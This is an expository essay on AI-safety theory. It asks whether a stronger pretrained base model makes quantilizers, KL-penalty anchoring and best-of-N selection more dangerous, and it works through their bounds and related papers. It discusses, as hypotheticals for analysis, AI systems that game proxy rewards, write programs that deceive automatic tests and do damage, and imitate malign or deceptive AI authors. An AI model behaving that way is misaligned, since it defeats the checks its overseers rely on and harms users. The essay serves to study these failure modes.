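# Whether a stronger pretrained model makes quantilizers and KL anchoring more dangerous

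## What quantilizers and KL anchoring promise

Quantilizers and KL anchoring are two ways to limit how hard an AI system optimizes. Both start from a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions or texts that the designers take to be mostly safe, and both limit how much better the system can do than a typical draw from it. The limit is needed because the system optimizes a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designers want. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a well-known failure in which a program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error got its best scores by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. An agent that had to stay close to the way people steer boats would rarely do that. In today's language models, the base distribution is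 usually a pretrained model, a network trained to predict text but not yet trained for reward.

Suppose a developer limits such a system to choosing among the best-scoring 1 percent of what its pretrained model would write, then swaps in a better pretrained model without changing the limit. The system could become safer, because a better predictor of careful people should act more like them. But a more capable model can also write a working exploit where the old one wrote broken code, and the top 1 percent may now contain that exploit. The swap may also matter little compared with the reward training that follows. The effect of the swap depends on what exactly the limit guarantees.

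### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor wrote about quantilizers in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. She presented them at an AAAI conference workshop in 2016. The *Quantilization* page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, presents the design more as a theoretical tool than as something to build.

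A q-quantilizer uses a base distribution B over actions, a score U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all actions by U, keeps the best-scoring ones until their probabilities under B add up to q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to B. When q = 1, it imitates B. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer of U over only the actions that B could have produced.

Everything outside the top fraction now has probability 0. What remains adds up to q, and to bring the total back to 1 the quantilizer divides by q. So an action inside the fraction gets probability B(a)/q, and an action that straddles the edge gets somewhat less. For every action a,

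Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

If 1,000 plans are equally likely under the base distribution and q is 0.01, the quantilizer keeps ten of them and raises the probability of each from 1/1,000 to 1/10, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative: money lost, people hurt, whatever the designers forgot to put into the score. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

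Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the base's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times the base's.

Nobody has to write c down, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost at once, including costs that nobody has thought of. But the guarantee is relative to the base: a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to do serious harm. If the base does serious harm in one draw out of a million, the ceiling is one in ten thousand, and if the base does it once in a thousand draws, the ceiling is one in ten. The quantilizer reaches that ceiling when all the harmful plans score in the top 1 percent, while harmful plans with poor scores are never chosen. The risk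 therefore depends on the harmful mass, which is the probability that the base gives to plans that do serious harm and also score well on the proxy reward.

The restriction to non-negative costs matters, for example, when ordinary actions have large side effects, half of them bad and half equally good, so that they cancel on average. The inequality still covers the bad half, but the base's expected harm from that half is already large, and the quantilizer may multiply it while losing the benefits that offset it. MIRI's announcement lists this among the weak points that Taylor found, along with repeated games. An agent that 0.1-quantilizes two decisions in a row separately can make a particular pair of actions 100 times more likely, and with three decisions the factor is 1,000. The fraction q has to cover the whole course of action for the bound to mean much.

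Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more out of the same limit. Among all distributions P over actions, the q-quantilizer solves this problem:

maximize Σ P(a)·U(a), subject to Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a) for every c ≥ 0.

Among all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible cost function, a quantilizer has the highest expected score. If the cost falls on a single action a, the constraint reduces to P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Since a could be any action, the same cap applies to all of them. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Carey's restatement of the theorem adds that a strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action with base probability zero, because that action could have an unlimited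 hidden cost.

### KL anchoring and best-of-N

Developers of language models mostly use a softer limit. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy P has moved from a base B:

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/B(x)).

This is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, taken over the texts x that P writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy drops half of what the base would write and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence from the base is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The sum runs over whole texts. A limit on each token, the word-sized piece in which a model writes, would let the total divergence grow with the length of the text.

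Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the usual training objective as

maximize (average reward r under P) − β · KL(P‖B),

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given distance. Some developers adjust β during training so that the divergence stays near a target, and the penalty then works much like a cap.

The problem has an exact solution:

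T(x) = B(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective in terms of T. For any policy P it equals β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖T). The first term does not depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore T itself.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior, the factor exp(r/β) as the evidence, and T as the posterior. They point out that without the KL term, the optimum would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, and that in practice models tuned this way become repetitive and less fluent. With the term, the tuned model remains a distribution over many texts, reweighted by the reward. On this reading, a developer who swaps the pretrained model but keeps r and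 β changes only the prior. If the new model doubles the odds of one text against another, the odds after tuning also double.

Korbak and colleagues want fluency and variety from the penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give it a purpose closer to safety. The reward in language-model training usually comes from a second network trained to predict human ratings, and this network makes mistakes. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which those mistakes are small.

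A developer can also skip the training and use best-of-N, which draws N texts from the base, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities when no two texts have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N then returns y with probability F(y)^N − G(y)^N. Since F(y) and G(y) differ by B(y) and neither exceeds 1, this probability is at most N · B(y). Best-of-N therefore obeys the same ratio limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, which makes it a practical substitute for one.

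Its divergence from the base is at most

ln N − (N−1)/N,

or about 3.6 nats for N = 100. Several earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, and a two-outcome example makes the gap plain: if the base produces a good and a bad answer with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without end. It comes close to the truth when every single text is improbable and N is not too large, which is the normal situation for long answers.

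Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the bound to compare best-of-N with trained policies on the same scale. They consider only divergences below 10 nats, because beyond that point policies show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. This limit is generous, since by the formula best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach it.

### How the two limits compare

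A quantilizer always respects a KL cap. For every action it can take, the ratio Q(a)/B(a) is at most 1/q, so every log ratio in the average is at most ln(1/q), and hence so is the average:

KL(Q‖B) ≤ ln(1/q).

With q = 0.01, this comes to 4.6 nats. A KL cap limits only the average log ratio, so it does not guarantee a limit on each ratio. The average can stay low even when a single ratio is enormous.

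Kwa and colleagues work out the simplest case, a policy that behaves like the base except that with a small probability α it does one rare thing x. Its KL divergence from the base is roughly α · ln(α/B(x)), where B(x) is the base's probability of doing x. If the base would do x once in a trillion draws and the policy does it one time in ten, the divergence is about 2.5 nats, well below a cap of 4.6. The 0.01-quantilizer, which satisfies the same cap, does x at most once in ten billion draws.

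The same calculation gives a ceiling for any kind of harm, if one assumes a reward that favours the harm as strongly as possible:

| Chance of harm in one draw from the base | Ceiling under a 0.01-quantilizer | Ceiling under a KL cap of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 75% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 38% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | about 18% |

If a new pretrained model gives harm more probability, the quantilizer's upper bound on the probability of harm rises in proportion. The bound under a KL cap rises slowly, but it was already high. With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, keeping the worst-case probability of harm below 1 percent would require the pretrained model to give harm a probability of around 10⁻²⁰².

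These are worst cases, and training with a penalty need not reach them. If the reward always lies between 0 and some maximum R, the exact optimum T makes any text at most exp(R/β) times as likely as the base model does, so the ratio is limited after all. The limit is looser when β is smaller. With R = 1, it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.05.

KL anchoring can give less protection if the reward has no such maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the base's rewards have a heavy tail (extreme values are rare, but less rare than any exponential curve would make them), some policy reaches any given average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. In a test where the KL penalty worked, they searched for token strings that would earn an undeservedly high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best string they found was so improbable under the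 chat model Llama 2 that producing it 1 percent of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The penalty therefore protects well against gibberish, but less well against a harmful plan in ordinary prose, which can have a great many wordings whose probabilities add up.

### The premise about the base

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the appeal of the KL limit as keeping very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base. By the arithmetic above, those outcomes must be extremely unlikely under the base, at least where the reward favours them. Quantilizers also need very bad outcomes to be unlikely under the base, but not as unlikely. Both methods therefore depend on a base that rarely does serious harm, and neither makes the base itself safer.

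Taylor proposed that people supply the base distribution. In its announcement, MIRI suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Hardly anyone would try this, so the base distribution gives it almost no probability, and a quantilizer seldom picks it even if a badly written goal gives it a high score. MIRI also concedes that everything depends on how one specifies the distribution.

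Carey quantified the premise by writing the performance that designers care about as V = U + I, where U is the score and I is everything the score leaves out. Human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if I, averaged over the demonstrations, is at least −k. This captures the idea that a teacher who forgets to mention something must still demonstrate it. If I is also never positive, the score can overstate an action's value but never understate it. A q-quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q, and the strategy with the best guarantee is always some quantilizer. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the possible hidden loss, k/q, from 10k to 100k, so the guarantee improves only if the top 1 percent of actions outscore the top 10 percent by more than 90k on average.

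The advantage disappears when the score can understate an action's value. Carey shows that if the losses the score misses are bounded but the gains it misses are not, either plain maximizing or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If neither is bounded, only imitation has any guarantee. That case is uncomfortably close to the situation of an agent with a broad task in the real world, where almost any action could turn out far better or far worse than its score.

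Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control problems, using recorded human play as the base. In all three, an agent that maximized the proxy reward gamed it. A simulated hopper rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers always earned more true reward than the maximizers, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. Compared with imitation, they did substantially better on the hopper at q = 0.01 and somewhat worse at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball, even though pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The worse results may be partly because Carey's quantilizers were networks that only approximated true quantilizers, in the pinball case from 380 recorded games. The experiments tested whether quantilizing helps, but not what a more capable base would do, because the base was always human play.

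For language models, nobody has the distribution of careful human behaviour to sample from. Developers do have networks that predict human text, and they adopted these as the anchor for practical reasons. Korbak and colleagues trace the KL objective from 2017 work on "conservative fine-tuning" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns which of two texts people prefer and a pretrained model then trains against it. Training starts from the pretrained model, which already writes well, so penalizing distance from it was the obvious choice. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base model. They name quantilization as a closely related approach. They also distinguish the trusted policy from the base model, which had been conflated in practice. The trusted policy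 is the behaviour of people who can be trusted at least to avoid the particular disasters in question, and the base model only approximates it.

The approximation is loose in places, partly because pretrained models reproduce offensive, biased and dishonest text from their training data, as Korbak and colleagues note, so the writers they imitate are not all careful people. Prompts loosen it further. Carey (2021) remarked in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that one can model a system like GPT-3 as a quantilizer over human text, but with very weak guarantees, because its q is as low as the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt can multiply the probability of a text by as much as one over the probability of the prompt. A prompt that appears once in a billion documents therefore allows a billionfold increase, and a request for the work of an exceptionally able author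 may be rarer than that. So k depends on the particular pretrained model and the prompts it will receive, and switching to the new model can raise or lower it.

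## The case that a stronger base model brings competent harm within reach

The argument that a stronger pretrained model makes an unchanged limit more dangerous has four premises.

1. A model that predicts text better gives more probability to skilled work, including the work of people who are skilled at deceiving others or doing harm.
2. A clumsy harmful plan scores badly on the proxy reward, so the optimizer discards it.
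3. A competent harmful plan scores well, so the optimizer keeps it and makes it more likely.
4. The budget limits how far the optimizer moves from the base distribution. A plan that the base already produces fairly often uses up little of that budget, however much harm it does.

If all four hold, an optimizer with a strong base model can reach harmful plans that would be out of reach under the same budget with a weak one. The argument requires only that more of the stronger model's harmful attempts succeed, not that it makes more of them.

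### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a program and scores each candidate with automatic tests. A weak and a strong base model have the same inclination, meaning they attempt a harmful strategy equally often. For each model, 1 percent of draws are attempts to write a program that fools the tests and does damage in use. The models differ in competence, meaning how often those attempts succeed, which is 1 percent for the weak model and 60 percent for the strong one. Assume also that a program that fools the tests outscores all honest work, while a failed attempt scores near the bottom.

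The harmful mass is the product of the two rates:

weak base: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

strong base: 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the top-scoring 1 percent of draws. All the successful deceptions fall within that 1 percent, so each becomes 100 times as likely, the maximum allowed by the bound in MIRI's announcement. With the weak base, 1 percent of the selected programs are deceptions and the rest are the best honest programs. With the strong base, 60 percent are deceptions.

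A KL cap of the same nominal size, ln 100 or 4.6 nats, needs a short derivation. Sort all texts into two groups: successful deceptions, to which the base gives probability h, and everything else. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to successful deceptions. Merging texts into groups can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so

KL(P‖B) ≥ p · ln(p/h) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−h)).

The two sides are equal when the policy keeps the base's proportions within each group, so the highest p the cap allows is the one at which the right side reaches 4.6. For h = 0.0001, that p is about 0.57, and the two terms are about 4.97 and −0.36. For h = 0.006, it is about 0.94, and the terms are about 4.77 and −0.16.

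Those are worst cases, and they require a reward that strongly favours deception. With a KL penalty instead of a cap, and with everything except successful deception earning the same reward, training multiplies the odds of successful deception by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the extra reward that deception earns. This factor has to be about 13,500 to reach 57 percent from the weak base, but only about 2,700 to reach 94 percent from the strong base. The table also shows a milder factor of 100 and best-of-100, which returns a successful deception whenever its hundred draws include one.

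| Share of outputs that are successful deceptions | Weak base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw from the base | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | 60% |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 45% |
| KL penalty that multiplies the odds by 100 | 1% | 38% |
| KL cap of 4.6 nats, worst case | 57% | 94% |

The strong base is worse in every row. The quantilizer's risk increases sixtyfold, while the worst case under the KL cap, which was already high, less than doubles. The argument therefore matters most for the methods that gave substantial protection with the weak base.

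In every row, the base affects the risk only through h, so on these assumptions the risk rises only if inclination times competence rises. To be as safe as the weak model, the strong one would have to attempt deception no more than once in 6,000 draws instead of once in 100. The rates in the example are invented, and how often real models of different strengths attempt deception would have to be measured.

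The break-even condition also limits how long the danger from any one kind of harm can keep growing. Competence can't exceed 100 percent, so a rise from 60 percent can increase the harmful mass by at most two thirds, while inclination can fall by any factor. The danger rises steeply when attempts go from nearly always failing to often working. But a model's competence differs from one kind of harm to another. A model that fools automatic tests most of the time may still fail almost every time against a human security auditor, so the same steep rise could come with a later model that often fools the auditor.

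### Does better prediction bring skilled harm with it?

Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to the text in its data, and some of that text is competent work of a rare kind. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked when a model trained this way gives rare, good responses enough probability for best-of-N to find them. For a data distribution D and a model M, they define the coverage profile as

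Cov_N = the probability that D(y)/M(y) ≥ N, when y comes from D.

This is the share of the data that the model underrates by a factor of N or more. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They also prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL(D‖M) / (ln N − 1).

If a model's divergence from the data is 1 nat over whole texts, it gives at most 17 percent of them a probability that is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. At 0.1 nats, the share is at most 1.7 percent. The paper's main theorem shows that this share can shrink faster than the bound suggests, and that the most severe underestimates disappear fastest.

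Chen and colleagues study successful answers to useful tasks, but they score success as 1 or 0, and their proofs do not depend on what earns the 1. One can therefore replace "a correct answer" with "a deception that fools the tests" and keep every step. This is an inference from the theorem, not a claim they make. It also requires a version of their assumption about the data, which must contain successful deceptions at some appreciable rate. Lower average prediction error also does not always mean better coverage. In their graph-reasoning experiments, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the divergence from the data kept falling.

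Better coverage reduces the number of samples needed to find a rare response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) states that the number of draws best-of-N needs grows in proportion to how rare the best responses are under the base. In the worked example, an even chance of seeing at least one successful deception takes about 6,900 draws from the weak base and about 115 from the strong one. In reward training, however, the samples come from the policy being trained rather than the base, and the paper cautions that the base's coverage may not persist.

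A theorem by Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, deals with harmful text directly. They treat the prompts behind a training corpus as a mixture in which a share α concerns harmful topics, meaning topics on which the true continuations are mostly harmful. They measure a model's error on a prompt by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of texts. The average error is then

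α · (error on harmful prompts) + (1−α) · (error on other prompts).

The second term is never negative, so the error on harmful prompts is at most the average error divided by α. The rest of the proof limits the average error on new prompts. With probability at least 1−δ, it is at most the training error plus

√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training prompts and the KL term measures how far training has moved a distribution over possible models, from π to ρ. Results of this form are called PAC-Bayesian bounds.

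Suppose that 1 percent of prompts concern harmful topics and that the average error is at most 0.001. The error on harmful prompts is then at most 0.1. If the true continuations of those prompts are harmful 95 percent of the time, the model's own continuations are harmful at least 85 percent of the time, on average. With an average error of 0.01, the bound on the harmful-prompt error rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues conclude that high-performing pretrained models will inevitably be able to generate the harmful behaviour in their corpus.

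The theorem limits how badly a good model can misrepresent harmful text. It sets no minimum on the error of a weaker model, which could even overproduce such text. Concluding that the stronger of two models puts more probability on harmful text therefore takes a further inference, which the paper does not make. The theorem also does not distinguish competent harm from clumsy harm, since a model that matches the corpus reproduces both.

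Matching the corpus also limits how often a model's deceptions would work. If one text in a thousand attempts a deception and half of those attempts would work, a perfect predictor given an unselective prompt assigns a probability of 0.0005 to a successful deception. Better prediction brings a model that garbles its deceptions only up to that level. For about 60 percent of its attempts to work, the relevant data must contain mostly successful attempts, or the prompt must ask for skilled authors. Developers do ask for skilled authors, because they want skilled work, so a success rate that high is more plausible for models as people use them than for unprompted ones.

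### Does the optimizer select the competent harm?

A quantilizer conditions the base on the event that a draw scores in the top fraction q. By Bayes' rule, the share of selected outputs that follow any given strategy is

(share of the strategy in the base) × (chance that it scores in the top fraction) / q.

For deception, the first factor is the base model's inclination to deceive, and the second, in the worked example, is its competence at deceiving. When competence is near zero, a quantilizer can look safe even if its base model attempts deception all the time. A good safety record with a weak base model may therefore mean only that its attempts failed, and that protection disappears once attempts start to succeed.

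The premise that clumsy harmful plans score badly applies to harm that requires skill, such as deceiving a scorer, but much less to accidents. A program can pass every test and still destroy a user's files because its author overlooked something, and weak models presumably write more programs like this.

The assumption that successful deception outscores honest work has a large effect on the result. Suppose instead that the tests have a maximum score, which sound programs and successful deceptions both reach. The weak base writes a sound program in 2 percent of its draws and the strong base in 50 percent. The top 1 percent is now a random sample of the programs with full marks, and the share of deceptions among them is

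weak base: 0.0001 / (0.02 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.5%

strong base: 0.006 / (0.50 + 0.006) ≈ 1.2%

The stronger base model still raises the risk, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 60, because it is also better at doing the task honestly. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks the model can rarely do honestly, and for scorers that can be manipulated into giving a higher score than any honest result would get.

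How much reward an optimizer can gain from a given budget also depends on the base. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves a ceiling for the case where the reward under the base is sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal curve with some variance σ². The proof starts from a standard inequality that holds for every λ > 0:

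λ · (gain in average reward) ≤ KL(P‖B) + ln(average of exp(λ · (r − mean r)) under B).

For sub-Gaussian rewards the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right side smallest gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(P‖B)).

A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows a gain of at most about 3σ, and doubling the gain takes four times the budget. If the upper tail is somewhat fatter, as in Mroueh's sub-gamma case with scale c, the ceiling rises by c · KL. If c equals σ, the same 4.6 nats could allow a gain of up to 7.6σ. For the still heavier tails that Kwa and colleagues studied, the gain has no ceiling.

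Mroueh points out that no better training algorithm can break the sub-Gaussian ceiling, and that one way past it is a base whose rewards have fatter tails. Mroueh presents this as a way to improve results, but it also suggests a risk in changing the base model. If the new model occasionally produces something the scorer rates far above the usual work, its upper tail is fatter, and an unchanged budget may allow more proxy reward than before. This is an inference from the theorem, which compares policies over one base and does not show that stronger models have fatter tails. The harm also depends on whether the tail consists of brilliant honest programs or successful deceptions, which the theorem does not distinguish. Mroueh does show that the true reward gains less when the proxy overrates what the policy writes.

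### Does the budget keep it out?

A policy that keeps only a set of texts with total base probability m, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the base of exactly ln(1/m), regardless of what the texts do. If the policy keeps half of the base's probability, for example, the divergence is ln 2 nats. In the worked example, a policy that produces only successful deceptions is 9.2 nats from the weak base but 5.1 nats from the strong one.

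*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on keeping long runs of reward training stable, describes the same weakness in practice. A policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" modes without a high penalty if those modes already exist in the reference distribution. Raising the penalty to an extreme suppresses useful exploration along with harmful degradation. The experiments support the claim that the budget limits departure from the reference policy rather than harm. However, they did not compare weaker and stronger base models, and their reference policy was the best checkpoint of an earlier training run, not the raw pretrained model.

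Even when the reward penalizes harm, the KL anchor limits how far training can suppress it. Su and colleagues observe that the KL term keeps every harmful text that the reference model could write among the possible outputs of the tuned model, although training can push its probability close to zero. This is because the exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies each base probability by a positive factor, so no nonzero probability becomes zero. If the reward lowers the odds of deception a hundredfold, the rate in the example falls to about 6 in 100,000 for the strong base and about 1 in a million for the weak base. The risk is much smaller in both cases, but it is still sixty times as high with the strong base.

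Reward training may still teach a model harmful behaviour that is nearly absent from its base model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that all-or-nothing rewards fail to teach behaviour with almost no base probability, while rewards that give partial credit can succeed. A weak base model is therefore less of a barrier when the reward gives partial credit for steps toward harm.

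Cohen and colleagues prove for an idealized learner that even when a predictor approximates a trusted policy well, a small KL divergence from the predictor guarantees little about divergence from the trusted policy. So even if better imitation brings the anchor closer to careful people, a policy kept close to the anchor may not act like them.

### The same argument in bits

One can restate the argument in terms of the information needed to specify a plan. In the most efficient code for texts from a base model B, a text x takes about log2(1/B(x)) bits, so likely texts have short codes. Choosing from the top fraction q supplies at most log2(1/q) bits of selection. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, enough to pick one plan out of a hundred.

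A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q = 2⁻ⁿ of its base distribution is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must describe its plan in about n bits. Suppose a plan that takes n bits to describe has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit plan then makes up a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the base, so the quantilizer chooses only plans that score at least as well. Conversely, in a numbered list of random draws from the base, one of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and stating its number takes about n bits. An optimizer limited to an n-bit message can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer by choosing from this list.

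A short message is safe only if dangerous plans take long messages to describe, and that depends on who reads the message. A message that picks one of a hundred plans by a novice burglar gets an amateurish break-in at best, but the same message may pick a plan that works if an expert wrote the hundred. In the worked example, singling out the successful deceptions takes 13.3 bits with the weak base and 7.4 bits with the strong one. The budget of 6.6 bits is therefore 6.6 bits short with the weak base and 0.7 bits short with the strong one, which matches the 1 percent and 60 percent risks, since 2^(−6.6) is about 0.01 and 2^(−0.7) is about 0.6. Moving to the strong base raises this risk as much as adding 5.9 bits to the budget would.

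A better model shortens the descriptions of competent plans, both good and bad. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, other descriptions get longer, mostly those of text that hardly anyone would write, such as garbled sentences and code that does not run. The bits version therefore explains why harmful plans come within reach, but whether an optimizer would select them over honest plans that have also come within reach still depends on the scorer.

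If prompting is a form of quantilizing, as RyanCarey suggested, a once-in-a-billion prompt can shift the output distribution by up to 30 bits. A developer who carefully keeps q at 0.01, which limits the quantilizer's own shift to about 7 bits, may therefore still get most of the total shift from the prompt.

### Power and danger together

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argued that a quantilizer over a language model becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. Jermyn starts with a model trained on human text and a prompt that describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single sample is about as powerful as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution.

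There are two ways to get more from such a system. One is to ask the model to write as an extremely capable person. It might then write as a biologist whose excellent invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. The other is to draw many samples and keep the best. That may yield a biologist more capable than any now alive, or the same biologist doing the best work of their career. It may also yield a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and well-meaning biologist, because both can produce text that looks like excellent research and the samples are chosen by how they look.

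Jermyn also thinks quantilizers need too many samples. A quantilizer needs about 1/q samples for log2(1/q) bits of selection, so ten bits take roughly a thousand samples. Jermyn thinks a larger model with longer training is probably the more competitive way to gain capability. But Jermyn compares different prompts and values of q over a fixed model. Applying the argument to a change of model requires adding the first premise of the general argument, that the larger model makes both the capable biologist and the competent impostor more likely.

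Commenters on the post question how much this shows. One replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety to matter much less than whether the training distribution is unsafe to begin with. This answers Jermyn's complaint that quantilizers add little, but it doesn't address the concern about a stronger base, because a base with more competent harm in it is an unsafe training distribution in this sense. Another comment was about the problem of unbounded hidden costs, and someone replied that they doubted useful bounds exist.

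Another commenter proposed that the developer ask only for fairly good biology and feed the model's outputs back into its training, so that the standard for fairly good biology gradually rises. Jermyn conceded that this might avoid a sudden jump from human authors to a deceptive AI, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model. Jermyn also reported not understanding "targeted impact", a variant in Taylor's paper that is supposed to escape the trade-off, so the post doesn't settle whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

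*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops the worry about deceptive AI authors in more detail. It gives the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was most likely played by outstanding humans but by 2022 was almost certainly played by machines. A model that predicts well has to reflect that change, so the stronger the work a developer asks for, the more probability the model gives to an AI author. Newer training data also contain more AI-written text, which raises the probability of an AI author even for ordinary work. Some of the AI systems the model then imitates may be malign.

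The paper supports this with GPT-3.5's article about the future of AI, which ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the model's fine-tuning may have taught it to call itself an AI, and it gave a human name when the byline came at the start of the article.

The stronger part of the case is a calculation about unlikely requests. Let m be the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing, and let s be the probability that the requested work appears by ordinary means. The paper assumes that such an AI could fake almost any observation, so the chance that it wrote the requested work is about m/(m + s). If m is one in a million and s is one in a thousand, that chance is 0.1 percent. If s is instead one in ten million, it is 91 percent. Whenever s is smaller than m, the work more probably comes from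 the malign AI than from a person.

Taking more samples adds to the risk. If each sample has an independent chance p of imitating a deceptive agent, a developer can expect to draw one after about 1/p samples. The exception is a model that already assigns probability 0 or 1 to such agents being common, in which case the samples are all safe or all unsafe together.

This changes inclination as well as competence in the break-even condition. The worked example kept inclination at 1 percent for both models, but it may rise if stronger models come from newer data and if people ask them for more impressive work. The paper holds that even a model far below superintelligence could do harm by guessing what a malign superintelligence would write. But a weak model's guess would often be poor, and by the example's arithmetic poor deceptions seldom survive selection, so this danger should also grow with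 the strength of the base model. One response the paper considers is to ask for less, using conditioning only for work that humans could plausibly have produced.

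## The proof that a better imitator does not tighten the constraint

A stronger pretrained model should also predict careful people more accurately, but this does not necessarily offset its greater competence at harm. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy close to the base model need not be close to the trusted policy. They also show, for an idealized imitator, that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with limited KL divergence from the imitator, and that training the imitator on more human behaviour barely increases the divergence required.

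### Why closeness does not carry over

Suppose careful people never take some action x, while the base takes it once in a thousand draws. Let T be the trusted policy, B the base, and P a policy that simply copies the base. Then

KL(P‖B) = 0

KL(T‖B) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001

KL(P‖T) = ∞

The divergence of P from T is infinite because P sometimes does something that T never does. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind in their proof, choosing a probability of x small enough to bring T as close to B as they like.

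The result also holds when the divergence is finite. If careful people take x once in a billion draws, a policy with a budget of 4.6 nats can still take x about 75 percent of the time, which puts the policy about 15 nats from the trusted one.

Pretraining on text from the trusted policy would make KL(T‖B) small, because the model's loss on each text x that people wrote is ln(1/B(x)). This loss is large when the model gives such a text far too little probability, but putting a thousandth of its probability on things nobody does adds only 0.001 nats per text. Training therefore penalizes the model much more for ruling out things people do than for allowing things they don't do.

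If a better predictor reduces KL(T‖B) to a millionth of a nat, B can take x at most about once in a million draws, and the ceiling under the same budget falls from 75 to 38 percent. This example alone suggests that better imitation might make the anchor safer, though slowly. The main theorem covers situations unlike anything in the training data, where most of that improvement disappears.

### A predictor that weighs every program

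Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrators act. Each hypothesis ν is a program that gives probabilities for the next action after any history, and each has a weight w(ν). The imitator's prediction, ξ, is the weighted average:

ξ(action | history) = Σ w(ν | history) · ν(action | history).

After each human action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, the ratio of their weights therefore stays the same, however long the record is.

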